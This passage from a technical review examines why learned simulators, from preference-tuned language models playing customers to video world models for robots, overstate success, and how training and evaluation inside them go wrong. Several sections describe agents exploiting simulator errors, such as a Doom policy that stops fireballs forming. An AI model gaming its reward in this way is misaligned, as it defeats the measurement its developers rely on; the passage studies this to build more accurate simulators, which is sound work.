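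Further training doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people. Centaur is a Llama model trained on participants' choices in an earlier, smaller collection of experiments. Binz and colleagues found that it predicted people better than its base model on tasks it hadn't trained on (effect size 0.28). Centaur also beat its base model in SimBench. It kept more of the base model's ability to forecast divided opinions than the ordinary instruction-tuned version did, although that version scored higher overall, at 16.6 against 8.5. Centaur was rewarded in training for matching what people did, much as CureWM, a robot simulator, was rewarded for matching what happened to altered movements.

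### Confidence after tuning

A researcher can get a forecast from a language model by reading the probability it gives to each possible next word, such as "yes" or "no", or by asking it to write a percentage. Likelihood training fits the word probabilities to real frequencies, and preference tuning then shifts those probabilities.

OpenAI published an early example in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report. The company tested the model's word probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions before and after tuning and calculated the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error rose from 0.007 to 0.074, meaning the average gap grew from less than one percentage point to about seven. OpenAI labelled the tuned model "PPO", after its reinforcement learning algorithm, but revealed little about the model's other training.

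More recent studies reached similar conclusions. Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory's prediction that base models are calibrated, and found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration on question answering. Hu and colleagues found that tuned models made much better forecasts when they stated percentages than when researchers read the forecasts from their word probabilities. Tuning therefore seems to leave some useful information about uncertainty in the model, but makes word probabilities a poor way to extract it.

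When a model forecasts its own success on an exam, overconfidence and optimism are the same thing. The two can differ when it forecasts what will happen to someone else. For example, a simulator that predicts a 99% chance of success when the true chance is 90%, and 1% when the true chance is 10%, is badly overconfident, but across equal numbers of both kinds of action it predicts the right number of successes. Poor calibration after tuning is therefore a reason to doubt a simulator's probabilities, but only the direction of the errors can show whether it is optimistic.

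### Simulated customers and their "easy mode"

The most direct measurement of optimism in language-model simulators comes from customer service. In the τ-bench benchmark, an AI agent helps a customer, normally played by a language model, change a flight or return a purchase. The agent has to follow company policy and use software tools, and an automatic check compares the final state of the database with the expected one.

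In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced that model with 451 people. Participants received the same written instructions as the simulator and chatted with the same agent, GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the tasks with 31 language models in the customer's role.

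The agent passed the automatic check 63.6% of the time with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, an effect that Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". With the most favourable simulator it passed 77.8% of the time, and so failed about two-fifths less often than with real people.

The simulated customers behaved differently in ways that could explain the gap. The next table compares people with GPT-4o.

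| Share of the customer's messages that... | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| include a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant typed fragments such as a name and a postcode, got an authentication error, and needed eight messages to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, gave the agent everything it asked for, and finished in three messages. When agents made mistakes, people sometimes became curt or accusing, while the simulators tended to apologise and suggest an alternative. The researchers counted these behaviours by matching words and patterns, so the percentages are approximate.

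Small differences of this kind can add up over a conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes eight exchanges, any of which can derail it. If each exchange goes well 95% of the time with a real customer and 99% of the time with a simulated one, the agent will succeed 66% of the time in reality and 92% of the time in simulation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a general limit on the gap for a fixed policy:

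| J_real − J_sim | ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i) δᵢ, summed over turns i = 0 to H − 1.

Here J is the average total reward, H is the number of turns, R_max is the largest reward in one turn, and δᵢ measures how far the simulator's replies differ from a real user's at turn i. An early error counts for more because it can affect every later turn. If δᵢ is the same at every turn, the limit grows with the square of the conversation's length. When only the final outcome earns a reward, as in τ-bench, the same argument shows that the limit grows in proportion to the length. The theorem covers errors in either direction, so it explains how a gap can build up but not why the simulators err toward success.

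Sounding unlike a person and inflating success are different faults. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged, across the groups, the absolute gap between the agent's success rate with a simulator and with people. For GPT-4o the average gap was 9.6 percentage points, so its overall inflation can't be larger than that. Two groups of real people differed by 8.1 points on the same measure, so GPT-4o was fairly accurate about outcomes despite its unnatural politeness. GPT-5.1 was closer to people in style and reactions to errors, but its average gap was 17.2 points.

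Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation gave the opposite result, with agents doing worse than they did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models having trouble following a detailed brief. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. A developer who saw only the lower success rate might conclude that the simulator was playing a demanding user, when it was actually failing to play its role.

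The researchers also tested language models as judges of the agent's work. Participants rated the agent after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. It overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%, but its ratings of task completion were slightly lower than the participants'. Its inflated ratings therefore reflect how it judged the agent's manner, and using it to count successes would have slightly understated the agent's success rate.

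Even the automatic check is an imperfect measure of success. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those that passed. The rise from 63.6% to 77.8% is a real difference between simulated and human customers on the same check, but the share of satisfied customers may not differ by the same amount.

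Zhou and colleagues compare tuned models with people but not with the models' own base versions, so their study does not isolate the effect of preference tuning. A tuned model's helpfulness could come from preference tuning, example answers or the prompt. When the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the average gap in the agent's success rose from 18 to 29 points. Adding personal details to the prompt is not an easy fix either. Binz and colleagues gave models each participant's age, nationality and other background, and this barely changed how well the models predicted that person's responses.

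A cleaner test would compare two versions of one model in the customer's role, such as an OLMo model before and after DPO. Both would already have learned from example conversations, so both should be able to play the part. Any rise in the agent's success rate would come from the preference stage. The 165 tasks and the human results already exist, so this test would be much cheaper than the equivalent experiment with a robot.

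### Models trained to write the user's side

User Language Models, from Tarek Naous and co-authors, avoid the assistant's habits by learning to write the person's messages. Li, Wang and colleagues report that the team trained the model on 384,000 existing conversations between people and chatbots, with the roles reversed. This is ordinary likelihood training on real behaviour. Naous and co-authors also found, according to Zhou and colleagues, that better assistants do not make better user simulators.

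The resulting model, UserLM-8b, was more realistic in some tests than in others. In Mehri and colleagues' comparison, it came closer to real users on writing tasks than any of the other 23 simulators, with a divergence of 0.411, against 0.466 for the next best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, it had an unfair advantage because its training conversations came from the same collection as the test. On coding tasks, several general-purpose models did better. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues gave UserLM-8b 62 out of 100 for overall similarity to people, compared with 76 for the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, and 92.7 for people compared with one another. Training on real users' conversations seems to help most with simulating open-ended chats like those in the training data, and much less when the simulator has to pursue a goal written by someone else.

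Training user simulators on real user messages also seems to produce better assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct prompted to play a person, and another was the same model further trained on real users' messages. Two other language models judged the conversations and supplied the reward.

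The researchers then asked 283 people to compare the results. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no detectable improvement, although its reward had risen during training. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the original and 57.3% of comparisons with the role-play-trained assistant.

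Automatic tests on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, gave a fuller picture:

| Simulated user during training | Wins against the original assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model, 14B | 55.4% |
| Same model, with a real opening message | 59.9% |
| Same model, with varied personas | 61.3% |
| Newer role-playing model, 32B, with personas | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users, 14B | 68.4% |
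| Fine-tuned on real users, 32B | 75.0% |

Better prompts helped the role-playing simulators. A larger model helped the fine-tuned simulator but made little difference to the role-playing ones. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was greatest in creative writing and role play. It was not statistically significant in maths or programming, where success depends less on how the user responds.

The simulator was fine-tuned from an instruction-tuned model, so earlier preference tuning evidently hadn't damaged it irreparably. The experiment shows the value of real user data, but not how much damage, if any, that tuning had done. It also doesn't measure optimism, because separate judges awarded the reward and a simulated user could be unrealistic without being easy to please.

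Wang, Yuan and colleagues studied agreeable users more directly and report that a prompted simulator often accepted an assistant's mistakes or gave away the answer. They trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, against that simulator and against a version they had calibrated by further training. The reward depended on how closely the finished text matched a reference (BLEU) for document editing, and on whether the final answer was correct for maths.

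| Training | Editing score (BLEU) | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| On fixed conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| With the agreeable simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| With the calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

The agreeable simulator made the model clearly worse at editing. It still helped in maths, where the calibrated simulator's 2.2-point advantage was smaller than the variation between training runs. This is possibly because a maths answer is right or wrong whatever the user thinks, whereas an editor has to find out what the user wants, and a user who accepts everything reveals little about that. However, the calibration data came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user with access to the correct answers, rather than from people. The study therefore supports training with a less agreeable simulator more strongly than training with a more human one.

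### Agents trained in simulated offices

The strongest counter-evidence comes from simulated software. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini imitate the office programs in the OfficeBench benchmark. The model received descriptions of the tools, the format of their responses, one sample run and the conversation so far. It had no access to the real files or calendars, so it had to make up plausible contents. It also decided whether the agent had finished the task, awarding 1 for success and 0 for failure.

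That set-up seems prone to optimism, since one tuned model both generates the outcomes and scores them. The researchers used it to train a Qwen2.5-7B agent with GRPO on tasks involving a single program. They trained another copy in the real software and tested both on harder tasks.

| Agent | Tasks with two programs | Tasks with three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
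| Trained in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Trained in the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The simulated office did at least as well as the real one, but it would be risky to conclude that it did better. Most of the paper's benchmark scores are multiples of 1/51 in the two-program test and 1/55 in the three-program test, which suggests that the tests have about 51 and 55 tasks. If so, the advantage is two tasks in one test and three in the other, which could easily be due to chance.

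Training on recorded examples gave similar results. Li, Inan and colleagues trained some agents to imitate real runs and others to imitate the same number of simulated runs. The two groups did about equally well on OfficeBench and on AgentBench, a mixed set of web and computer tasks, but the agents trained on simulated runs did better on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Simulated runs are easy to produce, and training on more of them improved the agents further. The τ²-bench result is weaker evidence about the real world, because a language model, GPT-4.1, played the customer in the test.

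These experiments show that a heavily tuned model can be a useful training environment, but not that its forecasts are unbiased, because nobody ran the same commands in both offices and compared the reported success rates. An agent can learn from a lenient simulator as long as better actions still tend to earn higher rewards. It would have more trouble if it found actions that the simulator wrongly rewarded, and 64 steps of training on simple tasks may have given it little opportunity to find any.

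Li, Inan and colleagues instead attribute the simulator's success to error messages that were more informative than the real software's. When an agent made a mistake, the real software returned a short, fixed error message. The simulated software returned a message explaining the problem, for example that a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could correct itself. Adding clearer error messages to the real software would be an easy way to test this explanation.

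## Training and planning inside an optimistic simulator

Longer training or a wider search gives an agent more chances to find actions that its simulator wrongly rewards. This model exploitation can happen without any intent to cheat. The optimiser uses the simulator to predict the return of each action in a set, and each prediction is the true return plus an error. Keeping the actions with the highest predictions favours good actions, but also those whose errors happen to be positive. The optimiser then varies the actions it kept, selects again, and repeats. Once the real improvements run out, most further gains in predicted return come from errors. The largest errors tend to occur far from the training data, where nothing has corrected the simulator.

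Learning algorithms routinely find loopholes like this. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, and one of its main categories is agents that break the intended limits of their training environment.

### Choosing the best of many

Choosing the policy that scores best can exploit even an unbiased simulator. Suppose 100 policies each succeed half the time in reality, and the simulator's estimates have independent errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the 100 errors is about 2.5 standard deviations on average, so the best-looking policy appears to succeed about 75% of the time. The figure would be about 65% with 10 policies and 82% with 1,000. Running new rollouts won't lower these scores if the errors are built into the simulator.

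*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proved a general result in decision analysis: anyone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed. The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, and this finding still held after Smith and Winkler corrected the paper's simulated figures in 2007. When one policy is much better than the rest, it usually has the highest estimate because of its true value rather than estimation error.

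Their remedy is to adjust each estimate toward what was plausible beforehand. Suppose the policies' true success rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors still have a standard deviation of 10. Then only a fifth of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between policies. The best-looking of 100 policies will score about 78%, and the adjustment moves that score four-fifths of the way back to the average, to about 56%, which is what the policy should achieve on the robot. The adjustment requires knowing how large the errors are, which for a learned simulator takes real trials. An optimistic simulator also needs a correction for its average error, which this example assumes is zero.

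In robotics, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the same effect the simulation optimization bias. They train a policy in n versions of a physics simulator, each with randomly drawn masses, friction coefficients and so on. If Ĵₙ(θ) is the average score of policy θ in those n versions and J(θ) is its average over all possible versions, the bias is

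E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max J(θ) ≥ 0,

where both maxima are over policies. It can't be negative because, in any draw, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy, and that policy's score averages out to its true value. The real loss can be larger than the bias, since the policy that wins in the sample may not be the truly best one.

Muratore and colleagues give the example of a person in a catapult who doesn't know whether the planet is Mars or Venus and wants to set the spring for the lowest possible launch. If every sampled planet is Mars, the optimiser chooses the setting that leaves the spring slack on Mars and predicts a launch height of zero. On Venus, where the spring is different, the same setting launches the person. They prove that sampling more versions of the simulator reduces the expected bias, but a developer with a single learned simulator has, in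 effect, only one sample.

All of this assumes that the real world is drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Learned simulators don't guarantee this, and their worst errors may all lie in the same place. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces this concern to Koos and co-authors, who suggested in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often depend on phenomena that the simulator models poorly.

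### Planning in a tilted simulator

Now suppose that preference tuning has tilted the simulator toward success. A planner can choose an action with a guaranteed payoff of 0.7, or a gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's expected payoff is 0.4. If the tuning rewarded each future by its payoff, with β = 0.5, the gamble's odds of success rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its simulated value rises to 0.83. The guaranteed payoff stays at 0.7 because that action has only one possible future, which leaves nothing to reweight. The planner takes the gamble and gets 0.3 less on average than the guaranteed payoff. It would make the same mistake at any β below about 0.8, and more rollouts would not correct it, because they would only estimate the tilted value more precisely.

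If every option is a gamble between success and failure from the same starting situation, the tilt preserves their order, as the earlier derivation showed. It therefore doesn't change which policy wins, but it does make the winner look better. At β = 0.5, the policy whose apparent success rate selection had raised from 50% to 75% would appear to succeed about 96% of the time. Selection and tuning can together give a near-perfect score to a policy that fails half the time.

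A policy can exploit uneven optimism in a simulator. If the simulator is accurate about firm grips but shows weak grips succeeding far too often, training will move the policy toward weak grips. Optimism that raises the log-odds of success equally for every action gives the policy nothing similar to exploit, but it causes a different problem.

### When every rollout succeeds

GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward. At a simulated success rate of 99%, all the rollouts in a group of eight will succeed 92% of the time.

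*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains policies on 64 groups per round in some experiments. It discards every group in which all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail. The table shows how many rollouts it would take, on average, to fill a round of 64 groups if every group had the same success rate.

| Simulated success rate | Groups with both outcomes | Rollouts needed for 64 such groups |
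|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 520 |
| 80% | 83% | 620 |
| 90% | 57% | 900 |
| 95% | 34% | 1,500 |
| 99% | 8% | 6,600 |
| 99.8% | 1.6% | 32,000 |

If the optimism is uniform, the few failures that remain are still informative. An action that works 40% of the time in reality has six times the odds of failing as one that works 80% of the time, and the tilt leaves that ratio unchanged. A developer with enough computing power could therefore still train a good policy by sampling until failures turned up. If the optimism is uneven, extra rollouts only reinforce the wrong actions.

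A graded reward, such as a judge's score out of ten, avoids ties but doesn't fix the problem. If all eight rollouts show success, their scores will differ only in lesser qualities such as smoothness or sharpness, and GRPO will train the policy on those differences as strongly as it would on the difference between success and failure.

### Fireballs that never form

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) ran into both problems in one experiment in *World Models*. They trained a policy to play Take Cover, a scenario based on the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They trained their simulator on 10,000 games played with random actions. It predicts a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player dies.

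In early trials, the policy found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. The player could even move in a way that made a fireball vanish as it was forming. This trick doesn't exist in the real game. The policy had an unusual advantage in finding it because its inputs included the simulator's internal state as well as the predicted frame.

To make cheating harder, Ha and Schmidhuber varied the simulator's temperature, τ, which controls how random its predictions are. At a low temperature, the simulator almost always predicts the most likely next frame. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

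| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that moves at random scores 210 in the real game, so the two policies with almost perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At τ = 0.10, Ha and Schmidhuber found that the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. This is an extreme case of uniform optimism rather than exploitation. Every policy survives, so training provides no signal to separate good policies from bad ones.

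The best real score came from a simulator that was slightly pessimistic, with fireballs that moved less predictably than real ones. Too much randomness also lowered the real score, because the simulated game became too hard to learn from. A developer could not have found the right temperature from the simulated scores, which were highest for the two policies that scored lowest in the real game.

This simulator was not preference-tuned, but the experiment supports one of the indirect routes to optimism suggested earlier, in which a simulator collapses onto its most common futures and those happen to be favourable. Here the sampling temperature caused the collapse, and the most common future was presumably a frame in which no monster fires. Tuning that narrows a simulator's predictions could do similar damage even if the tuning reward had nothing to do with success.

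### Compounding errors and short rollouts

A simulator's errors also build up, because each predicted frame becomes the input for the next prediction. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, put a limit on the damage. Let η be a policy's true return and η̂ its return in the simulator. They prove that

η ≥ η̂ − 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² − 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ).

Here r_max is the largest reward in one step, ε_m is the simulator's error per step, ε_π measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. 1/(1 − γ) acts as the effective length of the task, and the gap can grow with the square of that length, as in the similar limit for simulated conversations.

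The guarantee can become uninformative over long horizons, even when the simulator's error is small. With γ = 0.99, the effective length is 100 steps and no policy can earn more than 100 r_max. If the simulator's error is 1% per step and the policy hasn't changed, the formula allows a gap of 198 r_max, which is larger than any possible return. At γ = 0.9, the same error allows a gap of 1.8 r_max, and the maximum return is 10 r_max.

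Their algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), therefore keeps simulated rollouts short. It starts from a state that the agent actually visited and runs the current policy for a few simulated steps. This lets it train on long tasks without long chains of predictions. MBPO also trains several networks on different samples of the data and picks one at random for each step, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on the quirks of any one network.

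The theory didn't originally support short rollouts, because the bound is best when their length is zero, which means not using the simulator at all. Janner and colleagues then measured how quickly a simulator's error grows as the policy changes, and found that it grows more slowly when the simulator has trained on more data. With this measured rate in place of the worst case, the bound is best with some simulated steps, provided the error is low enough. On their benchmarks, short rollouts and multiple networks were together enough to prevent exploitation.

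The method is still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes training runs with 5 to 20 simulated steps for every real one, where the real steps limit the simulator's bias. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO by estimating where the simulator is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

Short rollouts limit how far small errors can accumulate, but they are a weaker defence against a simulator that overpredicts success, because a grasp may succeed or fail within a few frames. If tuning has raised the probability that the gripper lifts the cup, even a rollout just long enough to include the grasp will contain the full bias.

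### Hallucinated success in robot training

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes up the same problem for VLA policies and video simulators. It defines hallucination as a systematic mismatch between simulated and real outcomes when a policy acts inside the simulator. In its main illustration, the simulator shows a successful grasp, but the real execution fails. The paper argues that reinforcement learning on such rollouts rewards the policy for exploiting the simulator's errors instead of making progress.

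WoVR changes how the policy uses the simulator in three ways:

- Some rollouts begin near critical moments in recorded attempts, especially where the current policy fails, so the simulator has fewer frames to predict before the important contact.
- Training ignores everything after the first success in a rollout, because hallucinations often dominate from that point on.
- After the first stage of training, the researchers run the improved policy in the real environment and update the simulator with the results.

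Ignoring the later frames doesn't help if the first success is false. A classifier checks the predicted frames and records a success when its estimated probability reaches 50%. Longer rollouts give it more chances to be wrong, which is another form of selection. If each of the 64 video chunks in a 512-frame rollout had an independent 1% chance of a false positive (an invented rate), the rollout would have a 47% chance of at least one. Starting near the critical moment reduces both this risk and the accumulated error.

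The researchers tested WoVR on the four groups of LIBERO tasks. All methods started from the same policy, which had learned from one demonstration per task, and all could use 2,500 rollouts from the conventional simulator that stands in for reality. Ordinary GRPO used its rollouts to train the policy directly, while WoVR and an earlier method, WMPO, used theirs to train a video simulator.

| Training method | Average success | Success on long tasks |
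|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 39.9% | 13.7% |
| GRPO without a learned simulator | 44.6% | 14.5% |
| WMPO | 46.2% | 13.7% |
| WoVR | 69.2% | 35.8% |

On long tasks, training in WMPO's simulator neither improved the policy nor made it worse. The lack of improvement fits the theory of compounding error. These policies start out competent, which may keep them closer to situations the simulator was trained on than a policy trained from scratch would be, like the one that played Take Cover.

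Updating the simulator helped WoVR more than starting rollouts at critical moments. On the Spatial tasks, full WoVR reached 81.5%, compared with 78.2% without the critical-moment starts and 71.0% with a simulator that stayed fixed throughout. The starting policy scored 61.5%, so training helped even in a fixed simulator. The benefit of updating is consistent with a changing policy that keeps moving into situations the old simulator predicts badly.

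After training with WoVR, a real Franka arm picked up a banana in 28 of 30 attempts, up from 14, and bread in 27, up from 23. Jiang and colleagues compared WoVR only with the starting policy in these trials, so the results show that training in a learned simulator can work, but not how much of the gain came from controlling hallucination.

### Discounting suspicious rollouts

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simulator fixed and reduces the reward when a rollout looks unreliable, similar to the uncertainty penalties in deliberately pessimistic models. It trains a detector by generating video for recorded actions, then measuring the video's image quality and how far it departs from the recording in image features, depth and motion. The detector learns to predict the combined measure from the generated video, the actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout.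 It doesn't need a recording of what happened next, so it also works on new simulated rollouts. If it gives a chunk of video a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, the reward R becomes (1 − αH)R, where α scales the penalty.

On 50 human-labelled chunks, the detector distinguished hallucinated video from faithful video with an AUROC of 0.94. Image quality alone scored 0.31, worse than chance, because the sharper clips in this small sample were more often hallucinated. Rewarding a simulator for looking good could therefore favour hallucinated video.

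The detector had a mixed effect on policies. The next table compares HaWMPO with the same training without the detector. This baseline is also the paper's reproduction of WoVR with a fixed simulator.

| LIBERO tasks | Starting policy | Without the detector | HaWMPO, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

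Raising α to 1 increased the Goal result to 66.2%, but choosing α after seeing the success rates means selecting among noisy results. On a real G1 humanoid robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, WoVR in 29 and the starting policy in 27. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The gains may be modest partly because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, which can cancel the discount. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight shows an entirely hallucinated success and the other seven get zero reward. With α = 0.3, the false success's reward falls from 1 to 0.7, but dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves its advantage unchanged at about +2.5. The discount has an effect only when the group also contains a success with a higher reward. If one genuine success gets 1 and the hallucinated one gets 0.7, their advantages are about +2.0 and +1.2, so training still reinforces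 the false success, but less strongly. Only a penalty close to α = 1 could remove its reward altogether.

A more direct approach is to learn from real outcomes how far to trust each comparison. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents that do household chores and science experiments described in text. At each step the agent samples several actions and takes one. A learned simulator predicts the next observation for each distinct action, and a second network estimates the chance of eventual success from there.

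These estimates are often poor guides. In a test on pairs of actions from the same situation, they identified the better action only 57% of the time, rising to 71% in the quarter of pairs with the largest gap between estimates. During training, the method actually tries some of the alternative actions, records how often gaps of each size identified the better one, and weights later comparisons accordingly. This serves much the same purpose as Smith and Winkler's adjustment, and it measures the size of the errors as training proceeds.

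With a similar amount of real interaction, success on the household tasks rose from 63.5% with ordinary PPO to 87.5%, and on the science tasks from 39.3% to 52.9%. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weighting from the effects of the other additions. The simulator predicts only one step ahead, and the policy still learns mainly from real outcomes, so it has little room to exploit the simulator.

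### Training in a more accurate simulator

*GroundedDream* provides the best evidence that a simulator's accuracy affects what a robot later learns, because it trains the same policy in two versions of one simulator and tests the resulting policies on real hardware. The "unaligned" version is an action-conditioned model based on Cosmos 3 Edge. The aligned version has a further training stage, which uses no human or AI preferences.

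In that stage, the simulator starts from a recorded opening image and predicts the results of the recorded actions, continuing from its own predictions for about three seconds. A separate video model, V-JEPA 2, converts the prediction and the recording into features that reflect how the scene changes. A critic network then learns to distinguish predicted from recorded sequences, given the same actions, and the simulator trains to reduce the difference.

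The aim is to match the distribution of recorded outcomes, which should preserve rare failures. Rewarding each prediction for agreeing with one recording would favour the more common outcome, as the tilt formula showed. With no alignment, the AUROC was 0.791. Matching features directly to each recording raised it to 0.813, and the critic raised it to 0.849. The original unaligned simulator had scored 0.712.

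Liu and colleagues attribute the original optimism to demonstrations that contain few failures, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the two versions. On the real robot, both versions trained on the same 80 runs of the starting policy for each task, and that policy failed in about two-thirds of its later trials. Adding failures to the data, as CureWM does, may therefore not remove all the optimism if the training loss gives little weight to the small part of the image where the failure happens.

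For the real-robot test, the researchers trained policies in both versions and ran each policy 50 times per task.

| Task | Starting policy | Trained in unaligned simulator | Trained in aligned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a bottle upright | 34% | 42% | 50% |
| Put a pen in a container | 26% | 40% | 60% |
| Stack three cups | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Insert a test tube | 30% | 36% | 46% |
| Average | 31% | 39% | 51% |

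The policy trained in the aligned simulator scored 20 percentage points higher than the starting policy and 12 points higher than the policy trained in the unaligned simulator. Chance doesn't readily explain either difference (p < 0.0001 and p = 0.016). Training in the unaligned simulator raised the score from 31% to 39%, but this gain is less certain because 200 trials per policy are too few to clearly separate the two rates. There is no sign that this training did harm.

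With three random seeds on each of two simulated tasks, training with the aligned version outperformed training with the unaligned version in all six comparisons. Averages rose from 73% to 88% on one task and from 77% to 97% on the other. Both versions supplied 64 groups with mixed outcomes in every round, so the unaligned version's weaker results can't have been due to a lack of learning signal. Its comparisons between rollouts must have been less accurate. Outside such an experiment, it would also take extra work to produce those groups with an optimistic simulator.

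The researchers also checked for exploitation directly. At the start, middle and end of training, they took 512 simulated rollouts from each version and replayed the same actions in the conventional simulator. They then scored how well the two sets of outcomes agreed, weighting successes and failures equally. Agreement rose from 63% to 80% in the unaligned simulator and from 70% to 86% in the aligned one, whereas it should have fallen if the policy had been learning to exploit errors. So over 50 rounds, the policies mostly moved toward actions that really worked. The score doesn't separate false successes from false failures, so the remaining disagreements could still include some exploitation.

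The unaligned simulator's optimism was clearer when the researchers used it to estimate the success rates of fixed policies. It overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. One policy turned on a stove in 42% of trials, while the unaligned simulator predicted 58% and the aligned one predicted 50%. Alignment raised the correlation between predicted and actual success across tasks and training checkpoints from 0.53 to 0.91 for one family of policies and from 0.82 to 0.96 for another.

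The largest error came from moving a bowl outside the range of positions in the training data. The policy then failed all 25 attempts, but the unaligned simulator predicted a 36% success rate and the aligned one predicted 4%. Errors by the classifier that counted successes can explain only part of such gaps. On videos with known outcomes, the classifier overstated the success rate by just 3 points, although it may make more mistakes on generated video.

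## Judging policies inside an optimistic simulator

An optimistic simulator is also a problem when a developer only wants to measure how often a fixed policy works. The policy is no longer being trained, so it isn't pushed toward the simulator's errors, but every false success still raises the policy's score.

To evaluate a policy, researchers run it in the simulator from many real starting images and average a judge's scores. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used 80 scene-instruction combinations, eight-second rollouts and human judges. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used 30-second rollouts and GPT-4o as the judge. Its 4,186 rollouts of eight policies took about 100 hours on an H100 GPU.

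Because the policy reacts to predicted frames, one error can decide the whole rollout. If the policy misses a cup but the simulator shows the cup in the gripper, the policy carries on as though it were holding the cup, and the simulator then predicts what happens to a held cup. This error raises the score. If the simulator makes the cup vanish instead, even a good policy has nothing left to place, so the score falls.

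Long tasks give false successes more chances to occur. Suppose a developer has tuned the simulator on clips of single grasps, with a one-point reward for success and β = 0.5, which raises a true success rate of 50% to 88%. A task that needs three such grasps in a row would succeed 12.5% of the time in reality but 68% of the time in the simulator.

### What each metric catches

Most papers report the Pearson correlation, r, between simulated and real success rates across a set of policies. It measures how closely the points fit a straight line, which need not be the line where the two rates are equal. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares only the order of the policies. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between simulated and real rates, and the average signed error shows whether the simulator is optimistic overall.

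The Gemini Robotics Team also uses the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which comes from work on a hand-built simulator called SIMPLER. For each policy, MMRV takes the largest real gap in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these gaps over all the policies. MMRV therefore penalizes swapping two policies more when their real success rates are further apart.

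The next table applies the metrics to four invented policies with true success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The middle row assumes each policy's success rate is the same in every starting situation.

| Simulated success rates | r | ρ | MMRV | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 55, 75, 95 (15 points added to each) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 15 points |
| 65, 83, 92, 97 (tuned toward success at β = 0.5) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0 | 34 points |
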